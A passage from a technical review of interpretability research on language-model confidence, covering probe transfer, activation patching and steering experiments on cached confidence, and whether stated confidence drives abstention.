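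They also found that the angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one will work in the other's domain. The angle explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot explained 98%. The nearly perpendicular probes that Poulis and colleagues found may therefore rank statements more similarly than the angle suggests.

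### Removing shortcuts from the answers

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, studied answers that the models wrote themselves, which is closer to a test of confidence. They considered three possible reasons why probes fail to transfer: the probes learn shortcuts, such as answer length; the probes are too simple; or the models have no signal that carries over between datasets.

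To remove shortcuts, they appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word fitted, meaning "True" after a right answer or "False" after a wrong one. All four combinations were equally common, so neither the answer alone nor the added word alone could predict the label. They trained small neural-network probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, alongside ordinary probes trained to predict correctness at the end of the answer. The figures are AUROCs.

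| Model | HaluEval, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, balanced | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six comparisons, although for Gemma and Llama the ordinary probes had done better on TriviaQA. We would expect this if the ordinary probes had relied on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. Neural-network probes also beat every linear probe in five of the six transfers.

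Balancing does not remove every shortcut. If short answers tend to be right, a probe can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. A linear probe can't combine two separate cues this way, but a neural network can, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have. The linear probes are therefore more informative about the model. The best one for Gemma still had an AUROC of 0.703 on HaluEval, which suggests that the model itself had related the added word to the answer.

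The added word may also prompt the model to make an assessment it had not made before. When the researchers left out the word and applied the neural-network probes to the end of the answer, the probe for Gemma still had an AUROC of 0.703, but the probes for the other two models did no better than chance.

### A missing quantity or a poor instrument?

The two main explanations for these failures are that the model has no common quantity for a probe to measure, and that it has one but badly trained probes miss it. The second is more likely for negation, because probes on the same kinds of hidden state gave good results when they used a later layer or when their training included negated examples.

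Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, show how much a reading can depend on how the probe is trained. They used statements that are neither true nor false because they are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. When they retrained the probe with these statements labelled as true, it rejected up to 32.7% of the true statements it had accepted before. The model and its hidden states had not changed, so the instability is in the probe, although Dies and colleagues describe it as the model retracting beliefs.

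For simple factual statements, the evidence favours a quantity that several topics share. The evidence is much weaker for counting and flattery, where probes worked only after training on labelled examples of the same kind. One can always defend the idea of a common quantity by fitting a new probe for each domain, but each new probe needs labelled examples, and the main use of a common quantity is to measure the model's confidence where nobody knows the correct answers.

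Almost all these studies also test whether a probe still predicts the truth after transfer, not whether it still predicts the model's own judgements. Lu's self-judgement direction did keep predicting those judgements across topics. Repeating the transfer tests with the model's judgements as the target would show how many of the failures are failures to measure confidence.

### Artificially induced uncertainty

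Another way to test for a common quantity is to create uncertainty in one setting and look for it in another. Hager and colleagues did this with the random noise described earlier and with unlearning, which trains a model to do badly on chosen examples. They argued that if probes fitted to the impaired model worked on the original one, the induced uncertainty must resemble real uncertainty.

By the Brier score, the method looks successful. Probes trained with noise beat the ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, and those trained with unlearning did so in 10. But always stating the model's accuracy on the test would have given a better Brier score than 21 of these 24 probes. (That forecast needs the test's answer key, which the probes did not have.)

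A probe that had learned to recognise uncertainty should also rank answers better, but unlearning improved the AUROC in only 4 of the 12 settings, fewer than noise did. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, noise reduced the calibration error of the probe at the end of the answer from 0.455 to 0.100, while its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.708. On the easy science test, noise increased the same probe's calibration error from 0.054 to 0.199. Generally lower outputs would explain all of these changes, since they improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

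This is weak evidence against a common quantity. Noise in the attention layers may damage the hidden states without making the model less certain, in which case the probe learned to detect damage. Researchers could check by asking the impaired model to judge its own answers and keeping only the questions on which its stated confidence fell. A probe trained on those questions would be more likely to have learned from uncertainty, so its ranking of the original model's answers would be a fairer test of whether there is a common quantity.

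## What happens to stated confidence when hidden states are changed?

A probe could pass all the tests described so far and still detect information the model never uses. To find out what stated confidence depends on, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the stated confidence changes too.

### What each kind of change can show

Restoring a hidden state in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and disrupting it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why both tests are needed, using an example in which two components, A and B, each send a signal to a third, C. If C needs both signals, disabling either A or B breaks the behaviour, but when both are disabled, repairing only one does not restore it. If C needs only one signal,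 repairing either component restores the behaviour, but disabling only one has no effect because the other still sends its signal.

Disabling a component may have little effect even if the component normally contributes a lot, because other components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the disabled component's contribution.

Patching results also depend on how the two runs differ. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds hidden states that represent the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of one sentence finds hidden states that represent the language. Two runs that differ in confidence usually differ in other ways, such as how famous the people in the question are.

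| Method | What researchers do | What an effect shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a chosen vector to a hidden state | Moving in that direction is enough to change the output | The vector may carry more than its label suggests |
| Patching after damage | Damage the input, then restore one hidden state | That hidden state is enough to recover some of the behaviour | It doesn't show which information in the state mattered |
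| Averaging-out | Replace a hidden state with an average over many runs | The model was using information specific to this run | A backup can hide the effect |
| Swapping | Insert a hidden state from another question | Something that differs between the two states affects the output | Everything else in the donor state comes too |
| Attention blocking | Stop one token from reading another | Information took that route | Information may take other routes, or have moved in earlier layers |

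### Computed on request or stored in advance?

Kumaran and colleagues used all five methods, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, to test two hypotheses about stated confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model assesses its answer only when asked for its confidence. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it assesses the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

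They had Gemma answer questions from TriviaQA, then showed it each question and answer in a new prompt. The prompt continued with a line break, a request to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. Each class began with a different token, so the first token Gemma wrote identified its rating. Gemma had answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had a calibration error of 0.12.

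Four positions matter most:

- **The colon before the answer.** Its hidden state can depend on the question but not on the answer. Gemma computes the first token of its answer from this state.
- **The line break after the answer.** This state can depend on the question and answer, but not on the request for a rating, which comes later.
- **The token after the line break.** This is the main control position.
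- **The final colon.** This state can depend on the whole prompt, and Gemma computes its rating from it.

If Gemma assesses the answer only when asked for a rating, the line break should hold no assessment to alter. If Gemma stores an assessment there in advance, changing the line break's hidden state should change the rating, and the effect should appear in earlier layers than it does at the final colon.

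The prompt opens by telling Gemma that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, which might itself lead it to assess that answer. Kumaran and colleagues reply that showing the model an answer produces the same hidden state as having it write one. But that is true only if the preceding text is identical, and Gemma had written its answers under a different prompt, which began with the confidence instructions. The experiments can therefore show that Gemma stores something before it reads the request for confidence, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

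### Steering the rating up and down

The researchers built a steering vector by averaging the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't be just the difference between right and wrong answers. They scaled it to 3% of the length of a typical hidden state, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states for 200 questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones.

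Adding the vector at the line break raised stated confidence from its average of 0.55, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed stated confidence, but mostly at later layers (30 to 35), as cached retrieval predicts. Steering had no effect at the control token, a colon within the rating instructions, or at the colon before the answer or the first answer token. It did have an effect at the last answer token, where Gemma has processed nearly all the same information as at the line break.

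### Damage and repair

In the patching experiment, the researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the initial vector of every answer token with an average. This hid the answer's content from Gemma but left the question intact, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored one original hidden state at a time.

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If the damage had reduced a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the control token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly everything, as expected, because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

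The hidden state at the line break is therefore enough to restore part of the rating. Patching alone can't show that this state contained a finished assessment, because the patch may have restored the identity of the missing answer, which the model could then assess from scratch at later tokens.

The researchers also left the answers intact and replaced the hidden state at the line break with the average hidden state from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, again mainly around layer 25, while the same change at the control token had no effect. The average does not necessarily represent medium confidence, so the researchers measured how much the ratings changed, not whether they moved towards the middle.

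### Transferring one answer's confidence to another

The swap test keeps the question and answer in the prompt the same but replaces the hidden state at the line break with a donor state from a different question. Suppose Gemma is almost certain that Thomas Jefferson was the third president, and the donor state comes from an answer about an obscure treaty that it rated "No chance". If the line break stores confidence, the rating for Jefferson should fall. The rating should change much less if the donor state comes from another answer that Gemma was almost certain about.

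Kumaran and colleagues found that low-confidence donors lowered high ratings and high-confidence donors raised low ones. Both shifts were larger than those caused by donors whose confidence matched the recipient's. The effect peaked at layer 26 and did not appear at the control token. They used 400 recipients with high ratings and 400 with low ratings, reusing some low-rated answers because only 221 were available. They matched donors to recipients on question and answer length.

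Every swap brings in foreign content, so foreign content alone can't explain why the rating moved towards the donor's. The swap must have transferred information correlated with the donor's rating. That information could be a finished assessment, or it could be a summary of the donor's question and answer. In the second case, the model could compute its rating at later tokens from that summary instead of from the text in the prompt, which would also move the rating towards the donor's.

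The steering results make this less likely. Averaging over 25 questions cancels most of what is specific to any one of them, so the steering vector contains little that the model could assess at later tokens. Both the vector and the donor states would still contain anything that the highly rated questions had in common, such as familiar names.

### Tracing the route

Attention blocking shows how information reaches the final colon. For this test, the researchers blocked attention in twelve consecutive layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that called for a digit from 0 to 9.

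| Token that can't read | What it can't read | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Control token | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon | Question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon | Line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer at the line break and then retrieve it at the final colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them. When the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed, compared with 40% when only the line break could still attend to it.

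These results count against the version of just-in-time computation in which the final colon reads the question and answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they rule out just-in-time computation, but in the longer prompt, tokens in the rating instructions could read the answer after the request had begun. The 40% of ratings that still changed also suggest that some of the relevant information bypasses the line break. In the shorter prompt, nearly 80% of ratings were preserved when the final colon couldn't read the line break. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one, though the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence that it dominates.

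*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an apparently conflicting result for models that process images as well as text. Masking up to 75% of a model's preceding reasoning lowered its stated confidence only slightly, and masking all of it raised confidence again. The two results are compatible because average confidence can stay the same while many individual ratings change, and because masking the reasoning is different from blocking access to a short answer.

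### Information that is present but has no effect

Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes at many positions to predict the rating and whether the answer was correct. The probes could decode both in many places, including the control token and the colon within the instructions, where steering had no effect. A researcher who chose a position by probe performance could therefore easily pick one whose hidden state does not affect the rating.

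The simplest explanation for the lack of effect at the control token is that the token holds a trace of the confidence information that mostly isn't used at later tokens. A backup copy elsewhere is an unlikely explanation. If the model used the control token but had such a copy, replacing the token's hidden state with an average might not change the rating, but steering that state or restoring it after damage still should, and neither did.

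The same caution applies to the choice of layer. The hidden state at the line break improved predictions of the rating most at around layer 40, but changing it affected the rating most at layers 21 to 26. By layer 40, the model may already have copied the relevant information to the final colon. A probe on the line break at that layer could predict stated confidence very well without showing what controls it.

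### Checks and replications

An intervention can change a rating just by pushing the model into a state that never occurs naturally. To check for this, the researchers compared changed and unchanged hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. For naturally occurring states at the line break, most pairs had a similarity between 0.998 and 1.000. Steering at strength 2 gave 0.999, within that range, but strength 5 gave 0.992 to 0.994, below it. The paper nevertheless describes all its interventions as staying within the natural range.

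General disruption is still a poor explanation. The same amount of steering moved the control token about as far without changing the ratings, and reversing the steering direction at the line break reversed the change in ratings. But the check may not be very sensitive. If hidden states for unrelated questions have a similarity above 0.998, they probably share a large component that hides smaller differences.

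The main pattern also appeared when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It appeared in Qwen2.5-7B too, although steering had less effect there. On multiple-choice questions, swapping mainly raised low ratings. Gemma rated most of those answers highly, which may have made the opposite effect harder to detect. The researchers didn't test whether small changes in prompt wording mattered.

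In the reasoning model Magistral Small, restoring or swapping the hidden state at the line break changed the ratings, but averaging it out had no more effect than the same change at the control token. Probing showed that information about the rating built up during the written reasoning, until the last reasoning token held about as much as the line break. This resembles Heimersheim and Nanda's example in which either of two signals is enough. The line break can supply the information, but it isn't necessary when the reasoning holds a copy.

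### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists disagree about whether people's confidence comes from the signal that produced their decision or from a separate assessment of it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, express the difference with a two-choice task, such as judging whether dots are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person receives an internal signal X_act and makes the choice a, which is right if the signal is positive and left otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given a signal X_conf and the choice itself:

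$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a)$$

A first-order model uses the same signal for a choice and for confidence in it, while a second-order model uses separate signals that are usually correlated. In the second-order model, people judge their own choice much as they would judge someone else's.

Suppose each signal averages 1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1, and that both directions are equally likely. Someone with a first-order system and a signal of 0.5 will choose rightward motion with a confidence of 0.73. Their confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because a signal favouring leftward motion would have made them choose that instead.

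Now suppose the person receives two independent signals. The first leads them to choose right, but the second, X_conf, is −1. On its own, the second signal would put the probability of rightward motion at 0.12. But the person's choice is also evidence, because with this much noise they choose correctly 84% of the time. Combining the two gives a confidence of 0.42, so the person thinks the choice was probably wrong. Experiments offer some support for the idea that people use their own choices as evidence in this way. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports that people judged their accuracy more efficiently when information about their own action was available.

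A language model's stated confidence could be a readout of the probabilities that produced its answer (a first-order account) or a separate assessment (a second-order account). Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account, partly because steering, restoring or averaging out the hidden state at the colon before the answer had no effect on the confidence rating. Gemma computes its first answer token from that state, so these interventions should have affected the rating if the first-order account were correct.

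However, the second-order category is broad. In Fleming and Daw's scheme, it includes a noisy copy of the signal behind the decision. They also describe an intermediate model in which a person can detect errors using evidence that arrives after the choice. Evidence against a simple first-order account therefore doesn't establish what Kumaran and colleagues call "sophisticated self-evaluation". Low ratings don't establish it either, because the floor of 0.5 applies only to two-choice questions. On an open question, the most likely answer can have a probability of 0.2.

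A model may also have a good first-order signal that its stated confidence doesn't follow. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models on visual judgements with two possible answers, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. They measured the gap between the scores that determine the two answers' probabilities. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more likely to be right. As the images became easier, the gap grew for correct answers and shrank for wrong ones, as it would for an ideal first-order observer. Fleming and Daw show that all three of their models of confidence can produce this pattern in confidence ratings, so finding it in a language model's ratings would not show which account is correct.

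### How much do output probabilities explain?

To test the first-order account more directly, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in Gemma's ratings they could predict from output probabilities. They used six summaries of the answer's token probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of their logarithms, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%:

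$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}} = 0.38$$

Elsewhere the paper gives an R² of about 0.75 for a probe at the same position. That figure is the total variance the hidden state explains, whereas 0.38 is the variance it explains beyond what the output probabilities do. The two regressions also penalized large weights differently, with a fixed penalty in one and a tuned penalty in the other. Because a hidden state has thousands of entries and there were only 3,000 examples, a poorly chosen penalty can let a regression fit noise. If the output probabilities explain 10% of the variance and the hidden state explains 75%, the hidden state must add at least 65%, so the 38% figure is probably too low.

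Noise in the ratings doesn't explain their weak correlation with output probabilities. Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If we treat this as the ratings' reliability and assume that the output probabilities contain no noise, correcting for attenuation raises the correlation between ratings and output probabilities from 0.32 to about 0.40. The output probabilities would then explain about 16% of the variance instead of 10%.

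Both figures apply to output probabilities from only the prompt under which Gemma wrote its answers. Kim and Kang showed that the probability of a fixed answer depends heavily on the preceding text, and they traced most of that effect to the instruction. Probabilities measured in the rating prompt might therefore predict the ratings better or worse. The six summaries also leave out the probabilities of other answers and of other wordings of the same answer. The test rules out a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities, but the ratings could still depend on how widely the model's probability is spread over different answers.

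### Is the controlling quantity an estimate of being right?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly worse than output probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75, whereas we might expect a richer evaluation to predict it better. A poor estimate could still be confidence, but much of the extra variance may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Kumaran later found that the hidden state just after an answer predicted whether Gemma 4 would go on to withhold the answer far better than it predicted correctness.

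The steering vector could represent how familiar the question is rather than confidence, since correct answers rated "Almost certain" probably involve better-known people and places than correct answers rated "No chance". Low-confidence donors in the swap test probably came from more obscure questions too, because the researchers matched donors on length but not on familiarity. Familiarity with the question can't fully explain the results, because confidence collapsed when the researchers damaged only the answer, although the question was as familiar as before. But stated confidence might still depend on how familiar the answer is, or how often it occurs with the names in the question.

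The model might also be rating how plausible an answer is. Kim and Kang had five open models rate correct answers and wrong ones that another model had given to the same question, and stated confidence barely differed between the two. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) go further in *ADVICE*, arguing that stated confidence often doesn't depend on the model's answer at all, and that this is a main cause of overconfidence. The collapse in Gemma's ratings after damage to the answer doesn't refute this, because a model's ratings could change when an answer is unreadable and still not differ between two sensible answers.

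*Wired for Overconfidence* has a more revealing test. The researchers took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B had rated with high confidence and replaced them with other answers. In one wrong answer, the model had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. They measured confidence as the model's average score for tokens for high confidence numbers minus its average score for tokens for low ones.

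| Replacement | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The paper concludes that these components respond to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true. But an estimate of whether the answer is right could also behave this way. If the model takes Feilden for an architect, it should be less confident that he was a politician, even though he was one. The result for "board game" is harder to explain. Such an estimate should score "board game" much lower than "priest", unless the scores had already reached their minimum. Plausibility alone doesn't explain the results either, because replacing one plausible occupation with another lowered the score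 almost as much as "board game" did. The model may just have been detecting that the answer was not the one it would have given.

The researchers had selected these wrong answers because inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. They excluded other wrong answers, for which inserting the correct answer raised confidence, from the main analysis. When they analysed those separately, none of the ten most important components were the same. The model may therefore also have a mechanism that responds to truth.

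Changing a model's stated confidence is also different from changing its estimate of whether its answer is correct. Steering the ten components cut Qwen's calibration error on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 0.551 to 0.103. But both models in the study answered only about 20% of these questions correctly, so always stating 20% would give a Brier score of about 0.16, where lower is better. The steered Qwen scored 0.159, and the steered Llama's best score was 0.199. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering the stated confidence on all questions.

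Combining the swap test with the reference texts suggested earlier could separate these explanations. Researchers could show Gemma the same question and answer alone, after the supporting text, and after a control text with the same names. They could then move the hidden state at the line break from each prompt with a text into the prompt without one. Both texts would make the names equally familiar. If only the state from the supporting text raised the rating, it would be much harder to explain the transferred quantity as familiarity or general plausibility.

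## Does the model use its confidence when it decides what to do?

A model that rates its answers could be producing plausible numbers that affect nothing else. The evidence for an internal estimate is stronger if the quantity behind the rating also guides a choice, such as whether to answer. Animals can't report their confidence, so neuroscientists study it through their choices. In an experiment that Kumaran used as a template, a rat judges which of two odours dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. If rats leave more often after wrong judgements, they must have some information about whether they were right.

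The nearest equivalent for a language model is abstaining, or declining to answer. One law suggested earlier for a nomological network was that raising only a model's confidence should make it less likely to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Abstaining still consists of writing one token instead of another, so it is less distinct from a verbal report than a rat's behavior is. But a habit of reporting high confidence would not explain why a model answers some questions and declines others.

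### Predicting which questions a model will decline

The questions came from SimpleQA, each with four options: the right answer and three wrong ones, of which one was similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale the output probability of the chosen option to match how often answers were right. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to state their confidence. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining, so the option to abstain could not have affected either measure.

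In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

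where C is the rescaled output probability from the first phase and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a high D means an easy question. For Gemma, the fitted values were 2.69, −5.58 and −0.84. On a question of average ease, with D at 0.66, Gemma would abstain 61% of the time if C were 0.3 and 23% of the time if it were 0.6.

For GPT-4o, the researchers added as predictors a score for how well text from Wikipedia matched the question and ten features summarising the question's wording and topic. A one-standard-deviation change in confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the same change in difficulty, the Wikipedia score or the strongest text feature.

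These controls have limits. The ten features capture only 23% of the variation in the text vectors they summarise, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for about a third of the questions. Gemma still abstained more on difficult questions after controlling for its confidence. For GPT-4o, all the predictors together gave a pseudo-R² (the usual substitute for R² with yes-or-no outcomes) of only 0.139, so they left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

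Stated confidence also predicted abstention, and it added information beyond the rescaled output probability in all four models. The last two columns of the table below show how much each measure raised the pseudo-R² when added to a regression that already included the other measure and the controls.

| Model | Stated confidence: AUROC for correctness | Output probability: AUROC for correctness | Stated confidence: gain for abstention | Output probability: gain for abstention |
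|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Gemma's stated confidence was hardly better than guessing at predicting whether its answers were right, but it added twice as much as output probability did to the prediction of abstention. In later experiments on four models, Kumaran also found that stated confidence, in the class format, predicted abstention better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

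A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If a model abstains whenever that estimate is below 0.6, the estimate predicts abstention perfectly, even if it predicts correctness badly. Kumaran gives this problem as a reason for the analysis described earlier, in which the part of stated confidence that output probability couldn't predict still predicted abstention but not correctness.

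Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's hidden state at the colon before its answer, using the first-phase prompt. This state predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after they accounted for both measures of confidence, and 0.75 after they also accounted for difficulty, the Wikipedia score and the text features. A probe trained on correctness added nothing (0.51). The hidden state therefore contains information about whether Gemma will abstain that neither measure of confidence captures. This might be confidence that both measures capture poorly, or a tendency to decline certain kinds of question, and the researchers don't settle which.

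### Steering Gemma towards or away from an answer

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", from which Gemma computes its choice. They started with questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained, and computed the margin

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

where C₁ to C₄ are the rescaled output probabilities of the real options and C₅ is that of abstaining. The steering vector was the average hidden state for 25 answers with large margins minus the average for 25 with small ones. They added or subtracted it on 500 other questions.

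Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

The vector controls abstention, but perhaps not by changing confidence. In the large-margin group, the best real option had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector therefore combines a difference in confidence with a difference in how close Gemma was to abstaining.

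### How much of the 67% follows from the definitions?

The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take, to find out how steering changed abstention. The route through confidence was the change in the margin between the best real option and abstaining:

$$M_1 = \Delta\max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - \Delta C_5$$

The route through policy, M₂, was meant to capture a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. To compute it, they fitted one curve relating the best real option's probability to abstention without steering, and another with steering. M₂ is the difference between the two curves at the probability observed in each trial. With X as the strength and direction of steering, the model is

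$$M_1 = a_1X + \varepsilon_1, \qquad M_2 = a_2X + \varepsilon_2$$

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors. The total effect of steering, c, comes from a separate regression on X alone and was −0.82. The confidence route, a₁b₁, was −0.55, or 67.1% of the total, and the policy route, a₂b₂, was −0.22, or 26.2%. The paper concludes that steering works mainly by changing confidence. But the remaining direct effect, c′, was −0.32, which is another 39%, so the three shares add up to about 132%. The researchers attribute this to the logistic curve and regard the relative sizes as meaningful. We can't read 67.1% as two-thirds of a whole.

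A more serious problem is that the mediator and the outcome are almost the same thing. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin m was below zero. M₁ is the change in that margin, so M₁ and the margin before steering together determine whether Gemma abstains. Any intervention that makes Gemma switch to abstaining must lower the margin, whether or not it affects confidence.

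Suppose a vector only makes Gemma more likely to write the digit 5, which stands for abstaining. Without steering, the average probability was 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for abstaining. If the vector raises the probability of abstaining to 0.35, the four real options share 0.65 instead of 0.75, and the best one falls to 0.32. Gemma now abstains, and M₁ is −0.15, which the analysis would count as a fall in confidence. But Gemma's relative preferences among the real options haven't changed, and the best one still has 49% of their total probability.

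The paper also reports that steering moved the probabilities of the best real option and of abstaining in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence of a confidence mechanism, because the five probabilities have to add up to one.

Kumaran and colleagues say they built the vector with the abstention option present because researchers usually take steering vectors from the context where they will apply them, and because this context should contain the representation of confidence that Gemma uses when it decides. They state that their mediation analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that the shift in confidence comes before the decision. They also controlled for question difficulty, which left the confidence share at about 71%. That control doesn't address the overlap, and the timing assumption can't be checked because the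 same five probabilities supply both the mediator and the outcome.

In the paper's fourth phase, the researchers measured GPT-4o's probabilities for the real options when it could also abstain, and found a correlation of −0.91 with abstention. They called this measure "post-decisional" because it already reflected the decision, and used first-phase confidence to predict behaviour instead. The mediator in the steering experiment comes from the same kind of prompt, so it may also reflect the decision.

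The 67.1% is therefore little evidence that steering works through confidence. The predictions from first-phase confidence and the separate contribution of stated confidence don't have this problem, but both are correlations.

### A vector that doesn't include the option to abstain

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by building the vector from first-phase prompts, in which Gemma can't abstain, and then applying it when Gemma can. They could also replace the mediator with the best option's share of the probability given to real options, which a simple push towards the digit 5 wouldn't change. Better still, they could steer the model and collect its stated confidence in a separate prompt.

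Kumaran came close to this design with Gemma 4 31B. In the two-prompt experiment described earlier, Kumaran extracted a direction specific to stated confidence from the hidden state just after the answer, using a prompt that didn't offer the option to withhold the answer. Steering along this direction shifted the model's later decisions to give or withhold its answers. This effect can't be an artefact of including that option when defining the direction.

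This is better evidence that stated confidence and abstention have a common source. Kumaran claims only that the rating and the decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision. Kumaran calls this state "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer, and doesn't think it is mainly an estimate of being right. In the hidden states, the direction separating answers the model would give from those it would withhold was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating right answers from wrong ones.

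A poor estimate of correctness could also be nearly perpendicular to correctness, so this doesn't rule out confidence. Researchers could distinguish confidence from commit-readiness by giving the model a reason to withhold an answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as a user's request to avoid spoilers. That should lower commit-readiness without lowering confidence.

### Thresholds and penalties

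In the fourth phase of the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues changed the decision rule. They instructed the model to rate its chance of being right without writing the number down, to answer if the rating was above a threshold of T per cent, and otherwise to ask for help. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, the threshold had a standardised effect on abstention of 1.03, similar to the 1.09 for first-phase confidence.

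The models did not follow the rule closely. When GPT-4o's first-phase confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at thresholds below 80% under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. These models can abstain more when told to be stricter, and they mostly decline questions on which they had been less confident. They would do this if they compared an internal estimate with the threshold, but also if they treated a higher threshold as a request for caution and declined the least familiar questions first.

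An independent test at the University of Southern California had a much less favourable result. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would cost λ points, and abstaining would score 0. As in the answer-or-pass test described earlier, a model gains by answering only if its probability c of being right is high enough:

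$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The researchers tested ten models from 2025 on school arithmetic, difficult science questions and HLE, a set of expert-level questions that the models mostly got wrong.

Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. GPT-5-nano had an average stated confidence of 0.51 on HLE, so at penalties of 10 or more it should have abstained on almost every question. Its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

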